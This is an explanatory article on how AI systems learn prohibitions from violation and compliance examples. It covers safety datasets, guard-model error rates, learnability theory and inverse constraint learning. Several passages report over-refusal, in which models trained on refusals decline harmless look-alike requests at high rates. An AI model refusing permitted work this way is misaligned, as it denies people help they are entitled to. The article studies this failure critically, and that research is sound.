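# Learning What Is Forbidden: Examples of Violations and Examples of Compliance

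## The two kinds of examples and how models use them

Machine learning systems learn their behavior from data, including what they must never do. For example, a chatbot should decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a warehouse robot should stay out of the aisle where people walk. Developers can write such rules down, but in training they mostly teach them through examples. These can show behavior that breaks a rule, labeled as a violation, or behavior that follows it. Many training sets include both.

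Suppose a company forbids its staff to send customer records outside the firm. One new employee spends her first month beside colleagues who all obey. She sees records go to other departments and never to a private address, but she can't tell whether that is a rule, a habit, or just that nobody had a reason to send them elsewhere that month. Another new employee gets a file of past breaches, such as a clerk who emailed a spreadsheet home to finish it over the weekend and a manager who passed a client list to a supplier. He knows those acts are forbidden, but he may not know what the clerk should have done instead, or whether sending an anonymized table to the auditor would also be a breach.

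Real employers hand out both kinds of material. The *Training Materials* page of the US Department of Defense's Standards of Conduct Office offers a conduct guide for new staff and an *Encyclopedia of Ethical Failure*. There is some evidence that the failures are worth including. *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) studied 59 experienced firefighters training for incident command. One group studied cases in which commanders made mistakes with severe consequences, and the other studied the same cases with the mistakes removed. The results gave "some support" to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. The study was small and its participants already knew the job, so it is weak evidence about beginners and no evidence about neural networks.

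### Terms

A *prohibition* is a rule that forbids some actions or outputs. People in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) call it a *constraint*. A *violation example* is an action, answer or whole episode that breaks the prohibition and is labeled as a violation. A *compliance example* is an action, answer or whole episode that obeys the prohibition.

An *unlabeled example* has no label showing whether it breaks the prohibition. Most records of real use are unlabeled. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used two large public collections of conversations to gather the tricks people use to get harmful answers out of chatbots. The researchers first had to run a moderation filter over the logs, then try the flagged prompts on a lightly safety-trained model and keep those that drew a harmful answer. That left about 16,850 prompts. The first employee's month of watching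 is also unlabeled unless someone assures her that her colleagues always follow the rules. Methods that infer constraints from demonstrations (recorded episodes of an agent doing a task) usually rely on a similar assurance.

### Imitate, classify, push away

Developers can do three different things with an example once they have it.

Developers can train a language model to imitate an example. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in the dataset more probable. Developers can also use the example, with its label, to train a classifier. A *guard model* is a classifier trained on labeled safe and unsafe text to check what goes into or comes out of a language model. It has to recognize harmful text but never has to write any. Finally, developers can train the language model to make the example less likely.

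Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, write the objectives for imitating and for pushing away side by side. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Training always tries to lower a quantity called the loss:

- to imitate a good answer y⁺, the loss is the average of −log π(y⁺ | x);
- to push away a bad answer y⁻, the loss is the average of +log π(y⁻ | x).

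The two expressions differ only in sign. Training on a recipe for poison makes the model more likely to produce the recipe under the first expression and less likely under the second, regardless of how the recipe is worded.

This is why a warning written inside the text may not help. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on insecure computer code, either presented as if it were correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked each model for ordinary programs that could plausibly contain a security hole. The model trained on the bare code wrote insecure code 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model trained on code with warnings and 16.7% for the model without fine-tuning. Every output of the warning-trained model also reproduced the warning format. The training objective was imitation, so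 the warning was more text to imitate. The study has one author and tested one kind of content on a model of three billion parameters, and a larger model might well make better use of the warning's meaning. But whatever the model's size, a label affects the sign of the loss only if the developer builds it into the loss.

Pushing away has its own weakness, because it doesn't specify a replacement. Suppose a model meets a forbidden request with full instructions 50% of the time, partial instructions 30% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. Training pushes the full instructions down to 10%. Because the model already favored partial instructions over refusing, most of the other 40 points go to them, and they are also a violation. Wang and colleagues report that Ren and Sutherland worked out this effect for a single training step. The loss also has no floor, since log π keeps falling as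 the probability approaches zero, so training can keep pushing long after the bad answer has become rare.

Developers therefore often combine the two. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares these options on questions where adding a "not" makes the original answer wrong. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the new correct answer, while *unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the old one. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, uses both answers and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

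To compare the positive and negative halves of DPO, Wang and colleagues estimated how an update from each half alone, at checkpoints saved during training, would change the probability of the finished model's answers. On prompts like the training prompts, the positive half had nearly all the influence. On related but unfamiliar prompts, the positive half had more influence at first, but the negative half had more later in training. They found this in two small models (Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B), using data about general answer quality rather than any particular prohibition. Still, the results hint that bad examples may matter most in cases unlike those a model has already seen.

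### Four types of safety data for language models

A training item for a chatbot consists of a request and an answer, and either can violate a rule. In practice, the items fall into four types.

| Request | Answer in the dataset | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refusal | Imitate |
| Forbidden | Harmful answer, marked bad | Classify or push away |
| Ordinary | Helpful answer | Imitate |
| Permitted, but looks forbidden | Helpful answer | Imitate |

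The plainest violation examples are harmful answers marked as bad. *BeaverTails* (2023), an early large collection, has 333,963 labeled entries covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 55.36% of the entries are labeled "unsafe". The crowdworkers agreed on that label 81.68% of the time, so they disagreed on a fair number of items. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) followed with 265,000 pairs, sorted into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Ji, Hong and colleagues generated the answers with Llama-family models, then used the dataset both to train a classifier and to fine-tune language models toward safer answers.

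*Refusal examples* pair a forbidden request with an answer that declines it. The answers can be very plain. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew every refusal at random from 20 stock sentences like "I can't assist with that." It added two ordinary requests for each harmful one and kept that ratio fixed to make its experiments comparable.

A model that learns to refuse may also start to decline requests that are allowed, which researchers call *over-refusal*. *Borderline permitted examples* are meant to address this. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a question about how to shoot someone with one about where to shoot a good photo. XSTest, a standard test set, has 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 that a model should refuse, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). For training, *FalseReject* (2025) supplies 15,000 pairs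 of a prompt and an answer, in which the prompt looks harmful but isn't. The pipeline in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) turns each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless prompt on the same topic, which it should answer.

Leaving these examples out can make a model refuse many harmless requests. The dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. Both kinds of request include plain versions and elaborate ones written like a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instruction data plus this dataset. With the full dataset, the model refused 1.6% of the harmless jailbreak look-alikes. With only the harmful requests and their refusals added to the general data, it refused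 54.4%. On the plainly worded look-alikes of XSTest, the refusal rates were similar (8.8% and 10.0%), presumably because the general data already included many plain requests with helpful answers.

Refusal examples don't fit neatly under violation or compliance. The answer follows the rules, so a model that imitates it copies only permitted behavior. But the request is for a violation, and a few thousand refused requests amount to a catalog of what is off limits, without including any forbidden answers. The examples don't identify which part of each request made it forbidden.

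Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how models respond to that gap. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of training requests. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary requests with helpful answers carried four-fifths of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.37%. The model had learned to associate refusal with the cabinet and the documents as well as the theft. Refusal-only training is an extreme condition, and a model that starts with almost no refusals may be unusually easy to push into refusing too much, but these caveats don't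 easily explain the 71.37%.

The stock phrasing of refusals may be part of the problem. Kim and Kim split refusals into the boilerplate ("I can't help with that") and the explanation that follows. The boilerplate led models to rely on surface cues, while training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable.

These results bear on the broader claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) that AI training should concentrate on what people reject. The paper argues that preferences are endless and depend on context, whereas prohibitions are discrete and finite, and anyone can check them one at a time. That may be true of the prohibition against helping a burglar, but it is clearly less true of the evidence a model gets about that prohibition, because a refused request about a filing cabinet is compatible with many rules.

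### Counting the mistakes

Anything that enforces a prohibition can fail by allowing a violation or by blocking something permitted. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, explains that the first failure exposes people to harmful content and the second makes the system annoying or useless. Researchers usually treat the violation as the "positive" case, so a *false positive* is a permitted item that the detector flagged.

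Here is an invented guard model that has checked 1,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of true violations that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted examples that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even with these rates, a third of the 135 flags are wrong. In real traffic, forbidden requests are usually much rarer than one in ten. With 100 forbidden requests among 90,000 permitted ones, the same two rates give 90 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones.

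The share of violations a filter catches means little without its false positive rate, and vice versa. When Ji and colleagues tested existing filters on their data in 2024, OpenAI's moderation service had a false positive rate of 0.2% but caught only 5% of the unsafe pairs. Their own classifier caught 94% with a false positive rate of 7.65%, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guard models each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but one wrongly blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions and the other 1.3%.

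The false positive rate also depends heavily on which permitted examples the tester picks. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged about 0.06% of math problems, programming exercises and general instructions. *Exstill* (2026) reports that four other guard models flagged between 9.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that *sound* harmful. The models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the prompts surely explain much of the more than hundredfold gap.

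Adding harmless examples to safety training data can reduce wrongful refusals but let more jailbreaks succeed. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers added an equal number of harmless look-alikes to a set of harmful prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals on two sets of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. The success rate of real jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in the better of two variants and from 3.1% to 7.9% in the other.

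Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. *AUROC* measures the scores without any threshold. It is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a detector might give two violations the scores 9 and 4, and three permitted examples the scores 6, 3 and 1. Of the six ways to pair a violation with a permitted example, the violation scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 5 catches one of the two violations and blocks one of the three permitted examples. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches both violations and still blocks only one permitted example, but the AUROC stays the same because the scores haven't changed.

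A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work well in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes AUROC from performance in use for detectors that read a language model's internal activity. It tracks recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold as the language model is updated. If such an update added 3 to all five scores in the example, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but the old threshold of 5 would now block two of the three permitted examples.

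## What each kind of example can establish in principle

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and any combination of them might be forbidden, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. If the agent is shown three permitted actions, each one eliminates half of the remaining rules. That leaves 128, including the rule that forbids nothing. Three forbidden actions would also leave 128 rules, including the one that forbids everything. Three examples of each kind would leave 16 rules and eliminate both of those extremes, but the agent would still know nothing about the other four actions.

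Examples of compliance alone can't rule out a rule that forbids nothing, however many there are, because that rule permits all of them. The same is true of violations and a rule that forbids everything. A learner that gets only one kind of example therefore needs some other reason to reject the extreme rule that fits all its examples.

The learner also needs a reason to think that whether one action is forbidden bears on whether another is. For example, if it is forbidden to email a customer list to your own private address, it is presumably forbidden to email it to your cousin. Learning theorists represent this background knowledge as a list of candidate rules that the learner starts with. The ten-action agent's list contains every possible rule, so it can't generalize at all. With a shorter or better structured list, a few examples may be enough to show whether many other actions are forbidden.

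### Gold's game

Mark Gold set out the standard way to study this in 1967, in *Language Identification in the Limit*. A "language" in this literature is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, but the mathematics works for any set of items, including a set of permitted actions. Gold's game has two players:

- An adversary secretly picks one set from a list of candidates that both players know. The list may be infinite.
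- The adversary reveals members of that set one at a time, in any order and with repeats if it likes, but every member must appear eventually.
- After each example the learner names a candidate. Nobody tells it whether it is right.

The learner wins, or identifies the set "in the limit", if all its guesses are correct from some point on. A good learner has to win whichever set the adversary picks and whatever order the examples come in.

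Suppose the examples are speeds at which delivery robots have legally driven, in whole kilometers per hour. The possible sets of legal speeds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, one for each possible speed limit, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, which means there is no limit. A learner could always guess that the limit is the highest speed it has seen. If the limit is 50, this guess is right once the learner has seen a robot drive at 50. But if there is no limit, the guess will always be wrong. The learner could instead always guess "no limit", but it would then be wrong whenever there is one.

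No cleverer strategy works either. The adversary shows the speed 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary repeats the current speed forever, and the learner loses because that speed was the true limit. If the learner makes every guess, the adversary ends up showing every whole number, so there was no limit, and the learner loses because it wrongly guessed one infinitely many times.

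In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can succeed on a list of candidates exactly when every candidate has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. Once the learner has seen a candidate's tell-tale, it can guess that candidate without the risk that the right answer is a smaller one inside it. For a limit of 50, the single speed 50 is a tell-tale, because every candidate that contains 50 also contains all the speeds below it. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of speeds also fits under some limit. If the highest speed in the set is 900, for example, the candidate {1, 2, ..., 900} contains the whole set and is smaller than the set of all whole numbers.

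The problem arises only because "no limit" is one of the candidates. Without it, the learner would succeed by guessing the highest speed seen so far. So compliance examples can teach a learner what the speed limit is if it already knows there is one, but not whether a limit exists.

For some infinite lists of possible rules, examples of compliance are enough to identify the right one. If a warehouse ships only full boxes, the permitted order sizes are the multiples of the box size. A learner who doesn't know the box size can take the greatest common divisor of the orders so far, which reaches the box size after finitely many examples and stays there. But lists like this are fairly special. Gold's negative result applies even to the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a very simple kind of computer can recognize.

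Now let the adversary show every whole number, each correctly labeled "permitted" or "forbidden". The learner numbers the candidates and always guesses the first one that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with the true one about at least one number, and is ruled out when that number appears. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true one, so after a finite time the learner always guesses the true one. This argument doesn't depend on speeds, so with labeled negatives, identification works for every *countable* list of candidates, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

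Gold's game is the same for violation and compliance examples, and which kind is more informative depends on which rules the learner thinks are possible. For speed limits, violation examples alone are enough, because one less than the lowest forbidden speed shown so far eventually equals the limit. (If there is no limit, there are no violations to show, and the learner can treat "no limit" as its default.) But suppose a website either rejects passwords up to some unknown length or has locked the account and rejects all of them. Rejected passwords of length 1, 2, 3 and so on never rule out a locked account, and the adversary's strategy from before works again. Only the two kinds of example together are enough for every countable list of possible rules.

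### Checking someone else's behavior

A developer may only need to know whether a particular model ever breaks a rule. Learning this from correct examples alone is no easier than learning the whole rule. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies the detection of false statements, but its mathematics applies to any set of acceptable outputs. Call the acceptable set K and the set of everything the model can produce G. The detector sees examples from K, can check whether any given item is in G, and has to settle on the correct answer about whether G lies entirely inside K. The paper proves that a detector with only correct examples can do this for exactly the lists that satisfy Angluin's condition.

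One half of the proof is simple. A learner that can identify K can compare G with it item by item, and any bad output will eventually turn up. For the other half, Karbasi and colleagues turned a detector into an identifier. The identifier keeps the candidates that contain every example so far. Some of these may include items outside K, which correct examples can never reveal, so it runs the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were a model's output. Once the examples have eliminated the candidates that lack part of K and the detector has eliminated those that go beyond it, the first remaining candidate is K.

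With labeled negatives, by contrast, a detector exists for every countable list. The detector in the proof checks whether the model would produce any of the items labeled "incorrect". If the model can produce an incorrect output, that output eventually appears in the labeled stream, and the detector then detects it.

This result is correct but somewhat disappointing. The detector never generalizes from one violation to another, and it succeeds only because it eventually receives a label for everything in the game. Nobody has a labeled list of all possible text, and detectors trained on realistic collections often miss new kinds of violation. Karbasi and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It supports the need for some negative labels, but it is much weaker evidence that a practical number of them is enough, and the paper leaves open how many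 are needed.

### Obeying a rule without knowing it

An agent can also follow a rule that it can't state. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the learner's goal from naming K to producing members of K that the adversary hasn't shown yet. The learner wins if all its outputs are valid from some point on. They found an algorithm that wins for every countable list of infinite sets, using only positive examples.

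Evenly spaced integers illustrate the difference. Each candidate is a sequence with any fixed gap. Some sequences start at any integer and only go up, such as 4, 10, 16 and so on, and others run forever in both directions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use these candidates to show that identification fails. The adversary shows a growing block of consecutive integers, and each time the learner guesses that the sequence starts at the bottom of the block, the adversary extends the block downward by one.

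But the learner needs only two examples to start producing valid output. If 4 and 10 are permitted, then 16, 22, 28 and so on must be permitted too, because every candidate that contains 4 and 10 also contains them. The learner can keep producing these numbers forever without finding out whether 5 or −2 is permitted.

The most encouraging theoretical result for compliance examples is that an agent that has seen only good behavior can eventually do new things while staying within a rule it will never fully know. But it may leave most of what is permitted undone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm keeps switching to smaller candidate sets as examples come in, and may end up producing from an ever thinner part of the target set K. In a chatbot, this would look a lot like over-refusal.

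They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this limitation. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that for most lists it can't. They required *breadth* as well as validity, meaning that the model must be able to produce every permitted item it hasn't seen, and nothing else. If a list fails Angluin's condition, no model that writes text piece by piece, as language models do, can achieve both from positive examples alone. This remains impossible even if the model may miss finitely many permitted items, at least for algorithms that eventually stop changing their output. With negative examples added, both are possible for every countable list.

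In this setting, violation examples are useful mainly because they let a cautious learner do more. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already avoids violations in the long run without ever seeing one, but it can't determine how far it could safely go. That algorithm is cautious by design, whereas nothing in plain imitation makes an ordinary language model adopt the narrowest rule that fits its data.

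### When the good examples may be bad

All of these results assume that the positive examples are permitted, which ordinary training text doesn't guarantee. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a game in which this assumption can fail. The game has two hidden sets: K, the target language, which we can think of as fluent and relevant text, and H, a harmful language that may overlap with K. The learner sees items from K labeled 1 and items from H labeled 0, and has to produce new items that are in K but not in H. If there are none, or only finitely many, it has to output a special symbol meaning "nothing safe to say".

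An item labeled 1 is therefore closer to an unlabeled example and is not a compliance example, since the same item may later be labeled 0. The violation labels are reliable, but there is no label for "permitted".

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first proved that no learner can always identify the safe part of K. Their adversary uses a strategy much like the one in the speed-limit game, but with violations. Each time the learner finds the right boundary for the harmful set, the adversary reveals one more harmful item just past it. The negative examples don't prevent this, because some items outside the safe set may never appear with either label.

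Safe generation isn't always possible either. Suppose K contains all the whole numbers, and H contains all the even numbers plus either the odd numbers up to some limit or all the odd numbers. If the limit is 7, the learner should produce an odd number above 7. If H contains everything, it should output the "nothing safe" symbol. The adversary labels the even numbers and 1 as harmful, then waits for the learner to try a larger odd number. When it does, the adversary labels that number and all the smaller odd numbers as harmful, and waits again. If the learner eventually stops trying, the labels fit an H with a limit, so the learner has failed to produce the safe numbers above it. If it never stops, the adversary ends up labeling every number as harmful, so the learner should have settled on the symbol.

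Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that, over all possible lists, safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Letting the learner look up whether any candidate lies entirely inside another doesn't help.

They also show that a learner can always succeed if every possible target K has infinitely many items outside every possible harmful set H. The learner picks items that are in a small candidate for K but outside a large candidate for H, and it never runs out of them. This condition is easier to meet when harm is defined narrowly, as in their example of a ban on all strings that contain the word "bomb". If the harmful candidates are so broad that one of them might cover all of K, the guarantee no longer holds.

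For chatbots, the positive condition seems more relevant than the impossibility result, because a chatbot rarely faces a situation where every possible answer is harmful. In the example with odd numbers, all the difficulty comes from having to recognize when nothing safe is left. Without that requirement, the learner could always name an odd number above every harmful one seen so far, and it would eventually be right if any safe numbers existed. The warning about broad definitions still seems reasonable, because a vague category like "content that could upset someone" might cover nearly anything.

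### What "in the limit" leaves out

A guarantee in the limit means that the errors stop eventually. It gives no date, and the date can matter more than the guarantee.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a list of only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. No fixed number of examples is enough to identify the true candidate, because the adversary can hold back the first odd-length string for as long as it likes. Generation is easier, because the learner can produce strings of even length from the start and never be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any finite list there is some fixed number of examples after which a learner can generate correctly forever.

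For infinite lists, the wait can be much longer. Cheng, arguing for training on prohibitions, describes them as discrete and finite. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) analyzes a very similar case, in which everything is permitted except a finite blacklist and the learner sees only permitted items. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies, so the learner's mistakes eventually stop. But for any number of steps, say a million, a blacklist can contain all of the learner's first million outputs and none of the examples it has seen. The learner would then have been wrong every time without any sign of it. Labeled violations would help, but if the blacklist has no pattern, each one reveals only one entry.

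*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) measures a learner by how many mistakes it makes rather than when it makes its last one. For a finite list of N candidates, the paper gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is ten for a list of 1,024. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner always outputs the new item for which the candidates containing it have the most total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner deletes every candidate that doesn't contain that example, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the learner's last output.

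Each real mistake therefore doubles the weight of the true candidate. The total weight never grows, because the deleted candidates weigh at least as much as the ones that double. The true candidate's weight starts at 1 and can't exceed the total of 1,024, so it can double at most ten times, and the learner makes at most ten real mistakes. The learner gets this guarantee from compliance examples alone, without finding out which of its outputs were mistakes.

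Ten mistakes are tolerable if the rule is about tone, but not if it is about nerve agents. Mistakes can also come very late. If two candidates share a million items, the learner can safely use those until they run out, and then it has to guess between the candidates. For infinite lists, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a learner must choose between making few mistakes and having the best known guarantees about when the last mistake happens.

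Computation and data also impose limits. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Generation* that even generation, the easier of the two tasks, can require more examples than any computable bound for some simple classes of language.

Finally, most of these games assume perfect data. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, constructed a collection of languages for which generation is possible from clean examples but impossible if the adversary adds a single false one. Leaving out a single true example has the same effect. Their framework allows uncountable collections, so this is a worst case and doesn't predict what will happen with real datasets. Still, real labels are noisy, as the disagreements among the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers showed, and it isn't clear how much of the theory holds for noisy labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy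 negative labels as an open problem.

Bai and colleagues also let the learner query whether particular items are in the language. No finite number of queries expands what it can generate in the limit, but unlimited queries let it identify any language on a countable list. Every real labeling budget is finite, so theorems of this type can't help a developer decide whether to buy a thousand labels or a million.

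### How the examples were chosen

Gold's adversary presents examples in the least helpful order it can. Real examples usually come from people who are doing a job or trying to teach something. If the learner knows how these people choose what to do or show, it can learn much more from compliance examples.

Go back to the ten actions, but suppose there are only two possible rules. Either all ten are allowed, or only the first five are. Each example is a random draw from the allowed actions, and repeats are possible. Under the stricter rule, each of the five allowed actions has a 1/5 chance of coming up on any draw. Under the looser rule, the chance is 1/10. Now five examples arrive, and all of them are among the first five actions. The evidence favors the stricter rule by

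(1/5)⁵ ÷ (1/10)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

A learner that started with even odds should now be about 97% sure that the other five actions are forbidden. After ten such examples the ratio is 1,024 to 1. But if even one example shows the sixth action as permitted, the stricter rule is ruled out, because that example has zero probability under it.

Compliance examples can make the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden very unlikely, though they never contradict it. A learner that knows the examples are random can treat the absence of the other five actions as evidence against it.

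This fails if the examples reflect habit. Suppose people stick to the first five actions because those are convenient, and would do so under either rule. Then the examples are equally likely under both rules, and the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many examples there are. In an intermediate case, people who are free to do anything choose one of the first five actions 90% of the time. Each example then favors the stricter rule by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. Five examples give about 1.7 to 1, and it takes 33 examples to reach the 32 to 1 that five random draws gave.

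A new employee who watches her colleagues for a month and never sees customer records leave the firm may learn almost nothing about whether sending them out is forbidden, because her colleagues may have had no reason to do it. Compliance examples can reveal a *binding prohibition*, one that rules out something the agent would otherwise have done. Some robotics methods therefore estimate how much reward an expert gave up by avoiding an act.

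Gaps in a set of violation examples are also weak evidence of what is allowed. A real incident file probably contains mostly breaches that people found tempting and that someone detected, so an act may be missing only because nobody wanted to do it or nobody was caught doing it. The gaps would suggest what is allowed if the examples were drawn evenly from everything that is forbidden.

Drawing examples at random isn't enough if the learner doesn't know the distribution. Angluin considered this case in 1988, with independent draws. Kalavasis and colleagues recount that no list that fails the 1980 condition becomes learnable this way. They strengthen the result by showing that, for any such list and any learner, there is a case in which the learner has at least a one in three chance of naming a wrong set infinitely often. The 32 to 1 figure depended on knowing that every allowed action was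 equally likely. Without that knowledge, a learner can't tell a forbidden speed from a legal speed that robots hardly ever use.

People seem to assume that a sensible teacher mentions whichever acts are rarer, the forbidden ones or the allowed ones. A learner who is taught only prohibitions can then infer that most other acts are allowed, and one who is taught only permissions can infer the opposite. Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus tested this idea in *Unspoken Rules* (2018). They trained participants on prohibitions, on permissions or on one of each, and looked at what people inferred about acts that the rules didn't cover.

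Across several experiments, participants who had learned prohibitions inferred that anything not forbidden is allowed, while those who had learned permissions inferred that anything not permitted is forbidden. Participants who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer that the rest was allowed, which showed some bias toward liberty. This tendency was weaker when the act was potentially harmful. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and Nichols, 2023) and *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) extended this research to children and to rules about what a person must do.

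Fine-tuning includes no assumption that the teacher is sensible. Unlike Nichols and Gaus's participants, the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals alone refused the harmless look-alikes too. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developers can't count on a model to fill the gaps in a list of prohibitions the way a person would.

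## Inferring constraints from demonstrations that obey them

A forklift driver takes pallets from a storage hall to a loading dock. The quickest route takes 9 minutes, but she always uses one that takes 12. She knows the building well and earns more when she delivers more loads, so she probably has a good reason. A likely one is that forklifts aren't allowed on the quicker route. An observer can guess this without ever seeing a forklift there.

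The driver gives up three minutes on every load, whereas the new employee's colleagues may have had no reason to send customer records out. Robotics researchers have built a family of methods on evidence like the driver's, and these methods are probably the best case for teaching a prohibition with compliance examples alone.

### Constrained decision problems

A *constrained decision problem* has five parts:

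- states, such as the forklift's position and speed;
- actions, such as turning left;
- dynamics, which determine the next state from the current state and action;
- a reward for each action in each state, such as minus one for every minute that passes;
- a constraint, which marks some combinations of state and action as forbidden.

A *policy* is a way of choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each forbidden step a cost c and set a limit ε on the total. Without the refinements, the agent looks for the policy that

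maximizes the expected sum of r(s, a), subject to: expected sum of c(s, a) ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, the constraint is *hard* and the agent may never take a forbidden step. A larger ε makes it *soft*, so some trajectories may exceed the limit if the average stays below it. Most methods below assume hard constraints.

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy, given the reward and the constraint. *Inverse constraint learning* aims to find the constraint, given the reward and demonstrations by an agent that obeyed it.

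Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay used the forklift argument to infer constraints in 2018. They sampled trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated one, and reasoned that each must contain something forbidden, or the demonstrator would have taken it. This doesn't show which part of a trajectory is forbidden. If the 9-minute route passes through a pedestrian aisle, over a ramp and past a paint store, a ban on any of the three would explain why the driver avoids it.

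### Three routes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the suspects by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They assumed that an expert usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones, with probability

P(route) = exp(R) / Z,

where R is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. Forbidden routes have probability zero.

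Suppose the driver has a third route, which takes 15 minutes. The rewards of the three routes are then −12, −9 and −15, and she takes the first. An observer can compare three possible constraints:

| Forbidden routes | Probability that she takes the −12 route |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| The −9 route | 95.3% |
| The −9 and −15 routes | 100% |

With no constraint, the −9 route is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the one she took. Forbidding it makes her choice about 20 times more probable. Also forbidding the −15 route adds only about 5%, because she would hardly ever have taken it. It would take 62 demonstrations without the −15 route to give as much evidence that it is forbidden as a single demonstration gives for the −9 route.

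So demonstrations can reveal a binding prohibition quickly, but they say very little about prohibitions on things the expert didn't want to do.

The table also shows a problem with choosing the most likely constraint. Forbidding a route that no one demonstrated never makes the demonstrations less probable, so if any combination of states and actions might be forbidden, the most likely constraint always forbids everything the expert didn't do.

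Scobee and Sastry avoided this by adding one constraint at a time. Their algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and considers simple constraints that each ban a single state, action or feature of the environment. It adds the one that removes the most probable undemonstrated behavior, then repeats. It stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted behavior closer to the demonstrated behavior by less than some threshold. They measured closeness by *KL divergence*, which for a single demonstrated route is −log P(route). In the forklift example, forbidding the −9 route reduces it by 3.0, and also forbidding the −15 route reduces it by a further 0.05. With the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, the algorithm would forbid only the −9 route.

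They tested the algorithm in a simulated 9-by-9 grid where agents had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, it found several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading to the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations wasn't surprising. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm often inferred constraints that didn't exist.

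They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated what the volunteers wanted from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear.

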